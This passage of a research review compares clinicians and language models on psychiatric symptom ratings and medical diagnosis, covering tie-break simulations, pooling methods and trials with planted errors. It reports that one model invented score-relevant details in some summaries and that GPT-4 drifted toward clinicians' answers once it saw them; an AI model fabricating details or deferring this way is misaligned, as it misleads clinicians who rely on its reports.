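None of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers required a p-value below 0.017 because they made three comparisons, and the p-value for mania was above that threshold. They also chose the best of ten models, in its best configuration, using the same three interviews on which they then compared it with clinicians, which they acknowledge inflates its score. The ten models averaged 63% without the definitions and 61% with them, and some did much worse with them. Because there was only one interview per disorder, the study can't show whether schizophrenia is harder to rate in general or just in this interview.

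### Too much inference and too little

The clinicians and GPT-5.1 made different kinds of errors. To compare them, Lenz and colleagues took the rating that the largest number of clinicians had chosen for each symptom. Across the three interviews there were 300 ratings, and the errors fell as follows:

| Error | Clinicians' most common rating | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated an absent symptom as present | 14 | 9 |
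| Rated a present symptom as absent | 6 | 5 |
| Rated a symptom present or absent when it was not assessable | 44 | 33 |
| Rated a symptom "not assessable" when it was present or absent | 5 | 37 |
| Total | 69 | 84 |

Most of the clinicians' errors came from inferring too much. When it was unclear from the interview whether a symptom was present, they usually decided anyway. GPT-5.1 did this less often, but it also made many errors by inferring too little.

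Some of those errors arose because GPT-5.1 had only the words, while the panel had watched the patient move and speak. On the nine symptoms that depend on observation, GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable" in 17 of 27 ratings, which was never the clinicians' most common rating. That is arguably the right answer about odd movements when the model cannot see the patient, but it leaves the symptom unrated. In the schizophrenia interview, GPT-5.1 got all nine of these symptoms wrong. Excluding them raises its accuracy there from 60% to 66%.

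The missing video only partly explains why GPT-5.1 used "not assessable" more than the clinicians did, because it also did so on the other 91 symptoms (19.4% of ratings against 11.4%). Over all 300 ratings, it gave that answer about 70 times and was wrong in 37. A clinician who asked the patient another question each time would therefore ask an unnecessary one about half the time. That may be tolerable, since asking an unnecessary question does less harm than recording a symptom the patient doesn't have.

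The clinicians' most common rating was right 77% of the time (69 errors), nine points better than the average clinician and five points better than GPT-5.1 (84 errors). Pooling clinicians' ratings is therefore an alternative to adding a model. No hospital will ask 40 people to rate every interview, so it would be useful to know how much of the improvement three or four clinicians would deliver. Lenz and colleagues do not report this, but they have published the ratings, so other researchers could work it out.

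### A simulated tie-break

The researchers used the same ratings to simulate a model supervising clinicians. They formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same video. If the two agreed on a symptom, their shared rating stood. If they disagreed, which happened in 35.5% of ratings, one of three tie-breaks decided the final rating. The first picked one of the two clinicians' ratings at random, the second used the rating of a randomly chosen board-certified psychiatrist who had seen the same video, and the third used GPT-5.1's rating.

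| Interview | Random choice | Board-certified psychiatrist | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 63% | 69% |
| Mania | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| Schizophrenia | 41% | 59% | 52% |

These percentages are the share of disputed ratings that ended up correct. A random choice is right less than half the time because, with three possible ratings, both clinicians are sometimes wrong. GPT-5.1 improved on random choice by 27 percentage points for depression, 25 for mania and 11 for schizophrenia. The board-certified psychiatrists improved on random choice by 21, 22 and 18 points, though only three of them rated the schizophrenia video.

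The effect on total accuracy is smaller because the tie-break changes only the disputed ratings. GPT-5.1's average gain of 21 points adds seven to eight correct ratings in every 100 (0.21 × 0.355 ≈ 0.075). The psychiatrists' average gain of about 20 points adds about seven. Both estimates are rough because pairs probably disagreed more often about some interviews than others.

Picking at random between two clinicians is, on average, the same as asking one, so the baseline is the average clinician's 68%. Adding the gain gives about 75% for two clinicians with GPT-5.1 as the tie-breaker. That is better than GPT-5.1 alone (72%), which would make it a case of complementarity, but slightly worse than the pooled clinicians (77%).

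The simulation did not include the most obvious alternative, which is to have a third ordinary clinician break the tie. A formula in Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, makes a rough comparison possible. Suppose that the question has a yes-or-no answer, that each clinician is right with probability *p* and the tie-breaker with probability *m*, and that their errors are independent. The final answer is correct if both clinicians are right, or if they disagree and the tie-breaker is right:

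accuracy = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*m*

With *p* = 0.68 and *m* = 0.72 for GPT-5.1, this gives 78%. If a third clinician replaces the model, *m* is also 0.68 and the result is 76%. On these assumptions, using the model instead of a third clinician adds two percentage points, and its main advantage is that it costs less.

In practice, clinicians' errors are correlated. Two yes-or-no raters with 68% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on 44% of items, but the German clinicians disagreed on only 35.5%, even though they had three options and so more ways to disagree. A third clinician adds less when clinicians make the same mistakes, and Berger and colleagues show that a model that makes different mistakes is then more valuable. The AMDP ratings give this idea mixed support. Lenz and colleagues found 12 ratings that more than 70% of clinicians got wrong and GPT-5.1 got right, but 30 that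 both got wrong. In another 23, GPT-5.1 was wrong and at least 70% of clinicians were right.

### What changes when a clinician sees the rating

No clinician in the study saw GPT-5.1's output. The simulation replaced the disputed rating with the model's, as if clinicians accepted it every time. In a real clinic, a psychiatrist might be persuaded by the model's explanation, accept its rating without thinking, or dismiss it. *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI’s Potential in Psychopathological Assessment*, a statement from the Central Institute of Mental Health, which led the research, warns that the simulation cannot show whether AI improves assessment in everyday practice.

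Evidence from other fields suggests that clinicians would often keep their own rating even when the model's was right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten sets of human judgments, including decisions about skin lesions and colonoscopies but nothing from psychiatry. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when they disagreed with it and it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. The radiologists in the knee-scan study described by Campagner and colleagues were also reluctant to change their minds.

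Berger and colleagues propose an alternative, the hybrid confirmation tree, that avoids persuasion. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. For yes-or-no questions, this gives the same result as using the AI to break a tie between two people, because both are majority votes of three. The order still affects workload and responsibility, because a second clinician is needed only when the first disagrees with the AI, and a human has always endorsed the final answer.

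Across the ten datasets, the tree was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who received the AI's advice. The second person sided with a correct AI in 71% of disagreements, twice the rate at which people accepted correct advice. However, they rejected a wrong AI in only 47% of disagreements, so the tree did about 12 points worse than advice when the AI was wrong. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. In a psychiatric service, the tree would be a bad choice if the model's errors fell mostly on the most important symptoms, such as signs of psychosis that show only in the patient's behavior.

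People who did well without AI made much better tie-breakers than people who did badly. The tree did worse than some forms of AI advice in a task where people alone were right only 51% of the time. A department that tried this with AMDP ratings would do best to reserve its senior psychiatrists for the disputed items, and would have to keep them from seeing the earlier answers. Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results by recombining people's unaided judgments, so they did not test how tie-breakers behave when they know that a colleague and a computer have disagreed.

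### Pooling whole diagnoses

Ratings are easier to combine than diagnoses, because raters all choose from the same few options, while two doctors can describe one disease in different words. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, solved this by translating each diagnosis into a code from a standard medical vocabulary. They then gave each diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, and multiplied the points by a weight for the accuracy of the source.

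A physician might list panic disorder first and an overactive thyroid second, while a model lists an overactive thyroid first and a heart-rhythm disorder second. If the two lists have equal weight, and first place earns 1 point and second place 0.5, the overactive thyroid scores 1.5, panic disorder 1 and the heart-rhythm disorder 0.5. The pooled list puts the overactive thyroid first, although the physician ranked it second.

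Zöller and colleagues combined diagnoses from physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases from general medicine. They used more than 40,000 lists of diagnoses from physicians and answers from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Adding one physician's list to a model's list improved accuracy for all five models, even though four of them were more accurate than the average physician. Adding the best model to a group of physicians improved accuracy more than adding another physician did.

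This was because the models and physicians missed different cases. Each model omitted the correct diagnosis from its list of five in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in about a third of those. The models resembled one another more than they resembled physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a second model is a poorer safeguard than a physician.

A model helps less as the group of physicians grows. Individual physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and a model supplied it in 31% to 51% of those. Groups of five physicians missed it in 22%, and a model supplied it in 17% to 32% of those harder cases. This fits the AMDP results, in which pooled clinicians had already corrected many of the errors a model could have caught. The cases came from a teaching platform whose editors may have left out routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard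 the improvement as an upper bound on what clinics would see. The models date from 2023 and early 2024.

Physicians in that study never saw the models' lists. Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases*, had physicians and models exchange lists in both directions for 35 hospital case records. Resident physicians became more accurate after reading the list from OpenAI's o1, the best of five models. The models became more accurate when they received the pooled lists of several physicians, but a single physician's list sometimes made them less accurate. Pooling seems to have diluted individual physicians' mistakes. The cases were complex hospital inpatients, so the result may not carry over to psychiatric interviews.

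### Interviews with people at risk of psychosis

Whereas the AMDP study used an actor, *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) used 678 transcripts from 373 research participants, more than three-quarters of whom were at clinical high risk of psychosis. People at high risk have milder forms of psychotic symptoms, such as passing suspicions or faint voices, and some go on to develop a psychotic disorder. To identify them, someone with specialist training must interview them for up to two hours.

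The team, led from Oxford and King's College London, tested 11 models that a hospital can run on its own computers, which avoids sending transcripts to an outside company. Each model used the first half hour of the interview to score the severity and frequency of up to 15 kinds of symptom from 0 to 6. The team compared these scores with those given by the trained staff who had assessed the participants.

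Llama 3.3 70B, the most accurate model, correctly classified 80% of visits. It flagged 93% of the visits at which the person met the criteria for high risk, but also 42% of those at which the person did not. The published figures imply that about 63% of visits met the criteria, so flagging every visit would have been correct 63% of the time. In a clinic where 20 of 100 people referred were at high risk, a model with the same error rates would flag 19 of them, along with 34 of the other 80. Its performance in a clinic could be even worse, because the comparison group consisted of healthy volunteers, while a clinic sees people with depression, trauma and other conditions that resemble early psychosis.

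The model's severity scores agreed fairly well with the staff's, with an intraclass correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. Trained raters have reached 0.79 to 0.88 with two older interviews of the same type. Two experts examined the 15 largest disagreements and judged that in about half of them the model had rated an ordinary experience as a symptom, such as mistrust in someone who had been treated badly. GPT-5.1 tended to make the opposite error on the AMDP items, often giving a symptom no rating at all. The models and tasks differ too much to say why, but clinicians checking a model's ratings evidently cannot assume that every model errs in the same direction.

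How the interviewer asks the questions also affects the ratings. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini estimate scores on the 24-symptom Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, using transcripts from the same research program. The model's total scores correlated moderately with the human ratings (r = 0.58) when the transcripts came from the structured psychosis-risk interview. For open conversations in English, the correlation fell to 0.39, and the model underestimated the totals by about ten points on average. It missed anxiety, guilt and hallucinations, perhaps because nobody had asked about them.

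Chen and colleagues also found that, for patients with at least two visits, o3-mini did worse from the latest transcript alone than a rule that repeated the clinician's previous score. It beat that rule when it was also given the previous score. The last rating on file is therefore the useful baseline for returning patients, and a model that cannot improve on it adds little.

Zhu and colleagues describe a human-in-the-loop system in which models produce provisional ratings and short summaries for clinicians to review. The University of Oxford's announcement of the study instead describes an intake workflow, in which AI collects information in advance and clinicians still see every patient and make the decisions. The Oxford team is now developing a voice-based system, ARIADNE, to conduct the interview itself. The study tested neither workflow, because trained research assistants asked the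 questions and no clinician used the ratings to make a decision.

Two experts checked a random tenth of the summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B and found that 93% fully represented the transcript. Severity scores that the experts assigned from the summaries alone correlated closely with the original staff's scores (r = 0.86). In 2.7% of summaries, however, the model invented a detail that affected the score, usually that the symptom distressed the patient or disrupted daily life. The wording came from the scoring instructions, so it would look plausible to a clinician who read the summary without the transcript.

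## Trials in general medicine: free use of a chatbot against a structured exchange

The diagnostic experiments with psychiatrists apparently compared participants' answers before and after they saw GPT-4's. Researchers in general medicine have randomly assigned physicians to work with or without a model, which separates the effect of the advice from the effect of a second attempt. In several trials, they also scored the model alone on the same cases. Two of the trials used the same six cases and the same scoring, but physicians used ChatGPT however they liked in one and followed a fixed exchange with it in the other. Comparing them gives a rough test of whether the way clinicians and models work together changes the result.

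The results may not carry over to psychiatry. The medical cases include examination findings and laboratory results, while a psychiatrist relies mostly on what the patient says, and the reference diagnosis is less certain. Models may also have a bigger advantage in internal medicine, where recalling an uncommon disease can solve a case. How physicians respond to advice they disagree with probably carries over better than the size of any improvement.

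### Physicians using ChatGPT freely

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, run in November and December 2023. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. The physicians received no training in prompting the model, and each had an hour for up to six cases. The cases describe real patients and come from a set assembled for a 1994 study of diagnostic software. They have never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training.

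For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers out of 19 without knowing which group each physician belonged to. The supporting and opposing findings were worth 12 points, the three possible diagnoses three, and the final diagnosis and next steps two each.

The score therefore mostly measures how well physicians justify their diagnoses. A physician who names the right disease, proposes the right next steps and lists three plausible diagnoses, but gives only half the relevant findings, gets 13 points (68%). A physician whose final diagnosis and next steps are only partly right can score higher, with 16 points (84%), by listing nearly all the findings.

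The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, the gap was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), or less than half a point out of 19. Physicians using GPT-4 were somewhat more likely to get the final diagnosis right and spent 82 seconds less per case, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 alone, running each of the six cases three times with a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its median score was 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians working without it. The confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 30 points, because GPT-4 gave only 18 answers. The difference equals about three points out of 19, and GPT-4 could have gained all three by listing findings more thoroughly, so the result does not show that it named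 the right disease more often than the physicians did.

### Why the physicians gained so little

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians prompted GPT-4 less skillfully than the researchers did. Physicians who already used language models more than once a month scored five points higher with GPT-4, and the others scored no higher. The groups were too small to establish a difference.

Alternatively, GPT-4 may have given good answers that the physicians discounted, as people often did in the judgments that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to score the model's answers in each chat and compare them with what the physician then submitted. Goh and colleagues saved the chats but do not report such a comparison.

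Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues made that comparison with a much newer model in an extended version of their 2025 paper, *First, do NOHARM*. In April 2026 they gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each, based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The physicians wrote management plans for two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but physicians with AI still scored below many of the models alone.

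The physicians left many appropriate recommendations from the chats out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's performance in those same chats. Physicians who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with higher scores. A large part of the problem, then, was that these physicians did not use good advice, and longer conversations would probably not have solved it.

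However, physicians may leave out a suggestion for reasons other than distrust. The automated grader counted an action as missing unless the plan stated it, and many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a physician might do routinely without writing down. Omissions in the 2023 trial may also have had other reasons, since physicians had ten minutes per case and had to type out evidence for and against three diagnoses.

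### Management decisions

A second trial by Goh's group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), examined decisions about treatment and further tests. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians worked through five cases that revealed information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so it clearly improved physicians' scores, but there was no sign that physicians using it did better than the model alone.

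Physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case. They also wrote more, and longer answers tended to score higher because wrong statements lost no points. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit to 3.7 points, which was still statistically significant.

On the questions about diagnostic decisions, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 12 points higher (3 to 21). They too had used the chatbot freely, with only basic training. Free use therefore does not always fail, and the disappointing result in the first trial may be partly due to its cases and scoring.

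Newer models have changed how physicians using a chatbot compare with the model alone. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the cases from both trials to OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. On the diagnostic cases, its median score was 97%, not significantly different from GPT-4's 92%. On the management cases, it scored 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone and 41% for physicians using GPT-4. The physicians in the management trial had matched GPT-4 partly because GPT-4 was weak at the task.

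### The structured exchange, step by step

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tried to fix the problem that the first Goh trial had exposed. They kept GPT-4 but wrote a long set of standing instructions that made it follow a fixed procedure with the clinician. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they tested it with 70 clinicians, 39 of them residents, who again had an hour for up to six cases.

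Twenty-seven clinicians used a first-opinion workflow, which began with pasting the whole case into the system. GPT-4 returned five diagnoses in order of likelihood, the evidence for and against each, and seven next steps. The clinicians then wrote their own answers and could ask for a synthesis that compared their reasoning with the model's.

The other 43 used a second-opinion workflow. They completed the answer form using only conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. GPT-4 was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering the clinician's answers. It then produced the synthesis, a table showing whether the clinician, the model or both had proposed each candidate diagnosis, with a short critique of the evidence. A clinician who had proposed pneumonia, for example, might see that GPT-4 had ranked a blood clot in the lung higher, with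 the findings that favored each. The clinician then had to revise or keep each answer. In both workflows, clinicians could question the system freely before submitting.

Clinicians scored 85% on average when the model went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, with a median close to 90%. Clinicians using GPT-4 did not score significantly differently from GPT-4 alone, but only 30 of the model's own answers were scored, so the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. Both workflows showed augmentation, since clinicians did better with the model than without it, but neither showed complementarity, which would require outperforming the model alone as well.

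### Does the design explain the better result?

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2023 trial to tailoring the model for collaboration. A better underlying model is unlikely to explain the improvement, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, but the trials also differed in other ways.

| | Goh and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | Nov–Dec 2023 | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 |
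| Used generative AI more than monthly | 42% | 67% |
| Introduction to the tool | None in prompting | Live demonstration |
| Conventional resources | 74% (median) | 75% (mean) |
| With GPT-4 | 76% (median) | 82% and 85% (means) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% (median) | 87% (mean) |

One difference is that Everett and colleagues had no separate group working without AI. Their 75% baseline comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, before those clinicians saw GPT-4's analysis. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore compares the same people's first and second attempts, as in the residents' experiment by Bang and colleagues. This matters because under this scoring, a clinician who looks again and adds a few findings gains points even without advice.

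The comparison between 75% and 85% is sounder because the groups were randomly assigned. The second-opinion clinicians' score on their first answers was almost identical to the 74% in the 2023 trial, which suggests that they did not hold back even though they knew they could revise later.

The advantage of a structured exchange over free use is also less certain than it appears from the headline figures. The model-first group gained 9.9 points (4.7 to 15), and the physicians in the 2023 trial gained two (−4 to 8). Assuming the trials are independent, these gains differ by about eight points, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 16. For the clinician-first group, the difference is about five points, and the interval includes zero.

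If the advantage is real, the synthesis may not have produced it. The model-first group, for whom the synthesis was optional, did at least as well as the clinician-first group. A simpler explanation is that the system made everyone paste in the full case and returned an answer covering every part of the scoring form, whereas in the 2023 trial a physician could ask GPT-4 one narrow question and never see its full analysis. Greater experience with chatbots may also have helped.

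To measure the effect of the synthesis alone, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to an ordinary chatbot, a complete answer from the same model, or that answer plus a synthesis. The second group is needed because the format of a model's advice can have a large effect on physicians' accuracy, as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found in a radiology experiment. In that experiment, a standard answer raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither increase was statistically significant.

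A structured exchange does not reliably raise clinicians to the model's level either. The *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* also used a planned feedback workflow, with 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Those who had assistance scored about 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone, as noted in the first section.

### Model first or clinician first

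Everett and colleagues measured an overall difference of three points between their two workflows, in favor of the model going first (−1.7 to 7.6). They designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it does not settle whether a smaller one exists.

The model-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. These parts of the answer most affect a patient, but they account for only four of the 19 points, so the difference is about a third of a point per case. It was also one of several secondary comparisons, any of which could have been significant by chance. The two groups did equally well on the supporting and opposing evidence.

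Clinicians took an average of 631 seconds per case when the model went first and 688 when they went first. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six clinicians who had not followed the instructions, all in the clinician-first group. Having the model go first could plausibly save some time, because clinicians then write their answers once instead of writing and then revising them.

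Clinicians in the clinician-first group recorded their answers before seeing GPT-4's analysis. After they saw it, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 falls were by a single point. The researchers' reanalysis of the chats suggests that GPT-4 leaned toward the clinician's answers once it had seen them, so going second may have weakened its contribution.

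Clinicians who see the model's answer first may shift toward it, as the X-ray readers in *Who Goes First* did. This helps on average when the model scores 87% and clinicians score 75%. It would do more harm in a psychiatric task where the model is wrong more often, so the small advantage of showing the model's answer first here is weak grounds for doing the same in a psychiatric clinic.

### What the pooled results add

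*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten peer-reviewed studies, found in a search up to June 2025, that compared clinicians with and without a language model. The studies measured such different things that each average combines results from only two or three of them.

For combined scores on diagnosis and management, two studies gave an average benefit of 4.88 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 9.12. These are almost certainly the two Goh trials, because combining their differences of 2 and 6.5 points by the standard random-effects method, which allows the true effect to vary between studies, gives the same average and interval. The pooled figure therefore summarizes those two trials and adds no evidence that their results hold elsewhere.

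The review also reports a prediction interval, from −31.65 to 41.42. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average effect. A prediction interval shows where the true effect in one further, similar study might lie, and a common formula for it is

prediction interval = average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average, τ is the estimated spread of true effects between studies, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the number of studies falls. From the two Goh trials, SE is about 2.2 points and τ about 1.9, so the square root comes to 2.9. With many studies, *t* would be close to 2 and the interval would run from about −1 to 11. With only two studies, *t* is 12.7, which stretches the interval to about 37 points on either side of the average.

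The interval is wide because two studies provide almost no information about how much results vary from one setting to another. The lower limit is therefore not a warning that a hospital might lose 32 points by using a model. For the same reason, a psychiatric service should not expect to gain 4.88 points.

The other averages are no more certain. Two studies suggest that clinicians with a model diagnosed correctly 1.59 times as often as those without, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74. Across three studies, clinicians took an average of 0.4 minutes longer with the model (−4.18 to 4.97), but about 70% of the variation between the results is more than chance would explain. In the two Goh trials among them, the estimates were a saving of 82 seconds and an extra 119 seconds. The review also found that drafted documents often contained factual errors, and that clinicians with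 a model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

A larger meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), covers 52 studies. According to Qian's *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), it found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across all fields.

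Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI passed the case on to the other. This finding is only loosely related to the order of opinions in Everett and colleagues' trial, where both groups eventually saw both assessments, but it may help explain why both groups did well.

### Newer models, familiar gaps

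Recent studies mostly show larger gains than the 2023 trial did. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without a model. Students with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model were right, and none of the others were. Students have much more to gain than specialists from the information a model provides about a disease.

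Experienced doctors can also gain a lot when the diseases are rare. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, first alone and then with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among intermediate physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The gains did not differ significantly between the two groups, which is another reason to doubt that only juniors benefit, a conclusion the *PsychBench* results might suggest. But like the *PsychBench* psychiatrists, these physicians were seeing each case for the second time when they had the model's suggestions.

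In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw the answers of a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, built on Llama 4 Scout. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The published counts imply that the system alone was right about 87% of the time, so this was augmentation without complementarity. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the system's was right, but not both. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 141 of these, or 64%. By the method of the worked example in the first section, they needed more than 22% to improve on their own first answers and more than 78% to beat the system. They fell short of the system mainly because they kept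 61 of their own wrong answers when it was right.

Practice might narrow that gap. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzes the 74 studies behind *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and argues that its pessimistic average reflects experiments designed with too little attention to human learning. That criticism fits the Goh and Everett trials, because their physicians saw at most six cases in an hour and the papers describe no feedback on whether the model had been right. Someone who works with one model for months might learn where it tends to fail. A psychiatrist would learn this more slowly than most physicians, because no laboratory result comes back a few days later to show who was right.

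## What happens when the model's advice is wrong

In the general medicine trials, the model's only errors were those it made on its own. To measure the harm from wrong advice, researchers have to add errors to the advice deliberately and see how clinicians respond. Few have done this with language models, and almost none in mental health.

### A trial with planted errors

The clearest such experiment is a study by Qazi and colleagues, which ran in Pakistan from June 20 to August 15, 2025, and appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from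 GPT-4o if they wished, alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians had access to the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out a scoring scheme much like the one in the first Goh trial, with most of the points for findings that support or oppose each possible diagnosis.

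| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had the same advice. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the groups did equally well on those three. If *d* is the loss on each flawed case, then

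average loss = (3 × 0 + 3 × *d*) / 6 = *d* / 2

An average loss of 14 points therefore means a loss of 28 points on the flawed cases. By the same arithmetic, correct top diagnoses would fall by about 37 points on those cases.

The preprint's abstract doesn't give results for each case, so the true split could be different. A physician who noticed an error in one case might have ignored good advice in the next, so some of the loss may have occurred in cases where the advice was sound. However, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The advice can't have misled physicians who never read it, so its effect on those who did was probably larger than the average suggests.

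### What the trial leaves open

Every physician in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that this training does not fully protect people from bad advice. Without an untrained group for comparison, it cannot show whether the training helps.

The trial also had no group working without GPT-4o, so flawed advice may still have been better than none. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial of 58 physicians, those with a model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Physicians in the first trial who received wrong advice half the time scored higher than the group with conventional resources, but the cases in the two trials may well not have been equally hard.

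The 50% error rate is also artificial, since a tool that failed so often would soon lose its users. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, but each one might be more dangerous, because people check less after a long run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment that first built up trust in this way. Twenty-seven radiologists read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The system was simulated, but the radiologists believed it was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

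*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports a study in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool argued convincingly for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the tool was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong.

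Based on the laypeople's figures, if the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the average change is 13(1 − *e*) − 21*e* points, which is positive as long as *e* is below 13/34, or 38%. If the tool were wrong in a fifth of cases, laypeople would gain about six points on average, but those who received wrong answers would still be much worse off than if they had not asked.

The reason is not obvious, but the primary care physicians may have resisted wrong advice better than the physicians in Pakistan because they could check a claim about a rash against the picture. Qazi and colleagues asked the physicians in Pakistan for written arguments about several diagnoses, and the flawed recommendation offered plausible text for all of them. Diagnosing a psychiatric case is more like the second task.

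Evidence from routine care is reassuring but indirect. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors showed little sign of copying the chatbot's output into their notes. But the researchers didn't plant any errors in that output, so the result doesn't show that the doctors would have caught one.

### Psychiatrists and wrong advice

An experiment published in 2023 tested whether psychiatrists, mostly staff at a large Canadian psychiatric hospital, recognize bad treatment advice. Eighty-three took part, most of them residents, and 74 finished. They read the full notes from four visits by a fictional patient with depression and social anxiety. Each note came with a short summary and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told half the psychiatrists that an AI had written the summaries and recommendations, and the other half that the patient's own psychiatrist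 had. Both groups saw the same text.

Two of the four recommendations were wrong, and so were two of the summaries. One recommendation was to lower the dose of a drug that was helping. One summary left out the side effects and serious stresses that the full note described.

On a five-point scale, the psychiatrists rated correct recommendations 3.37 on average and wrong ones 1.80. They penalized bad summaries less, rating them 2.95 on average against 3.60 for good ones, even though they had the full note for comparison. They may have thought that a poor summary does less harm than a poor recommendation, or they may have disagreed about what a summary should include. A clinician who relies on a summary instead of the full record is less likely to notice what is missing.

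The psychiatrists rated correct recommendations lower when the label led them to believe that an AI had written them (3.13 against 3.61). They rated wrong recommendations about equally badly whatever the label.

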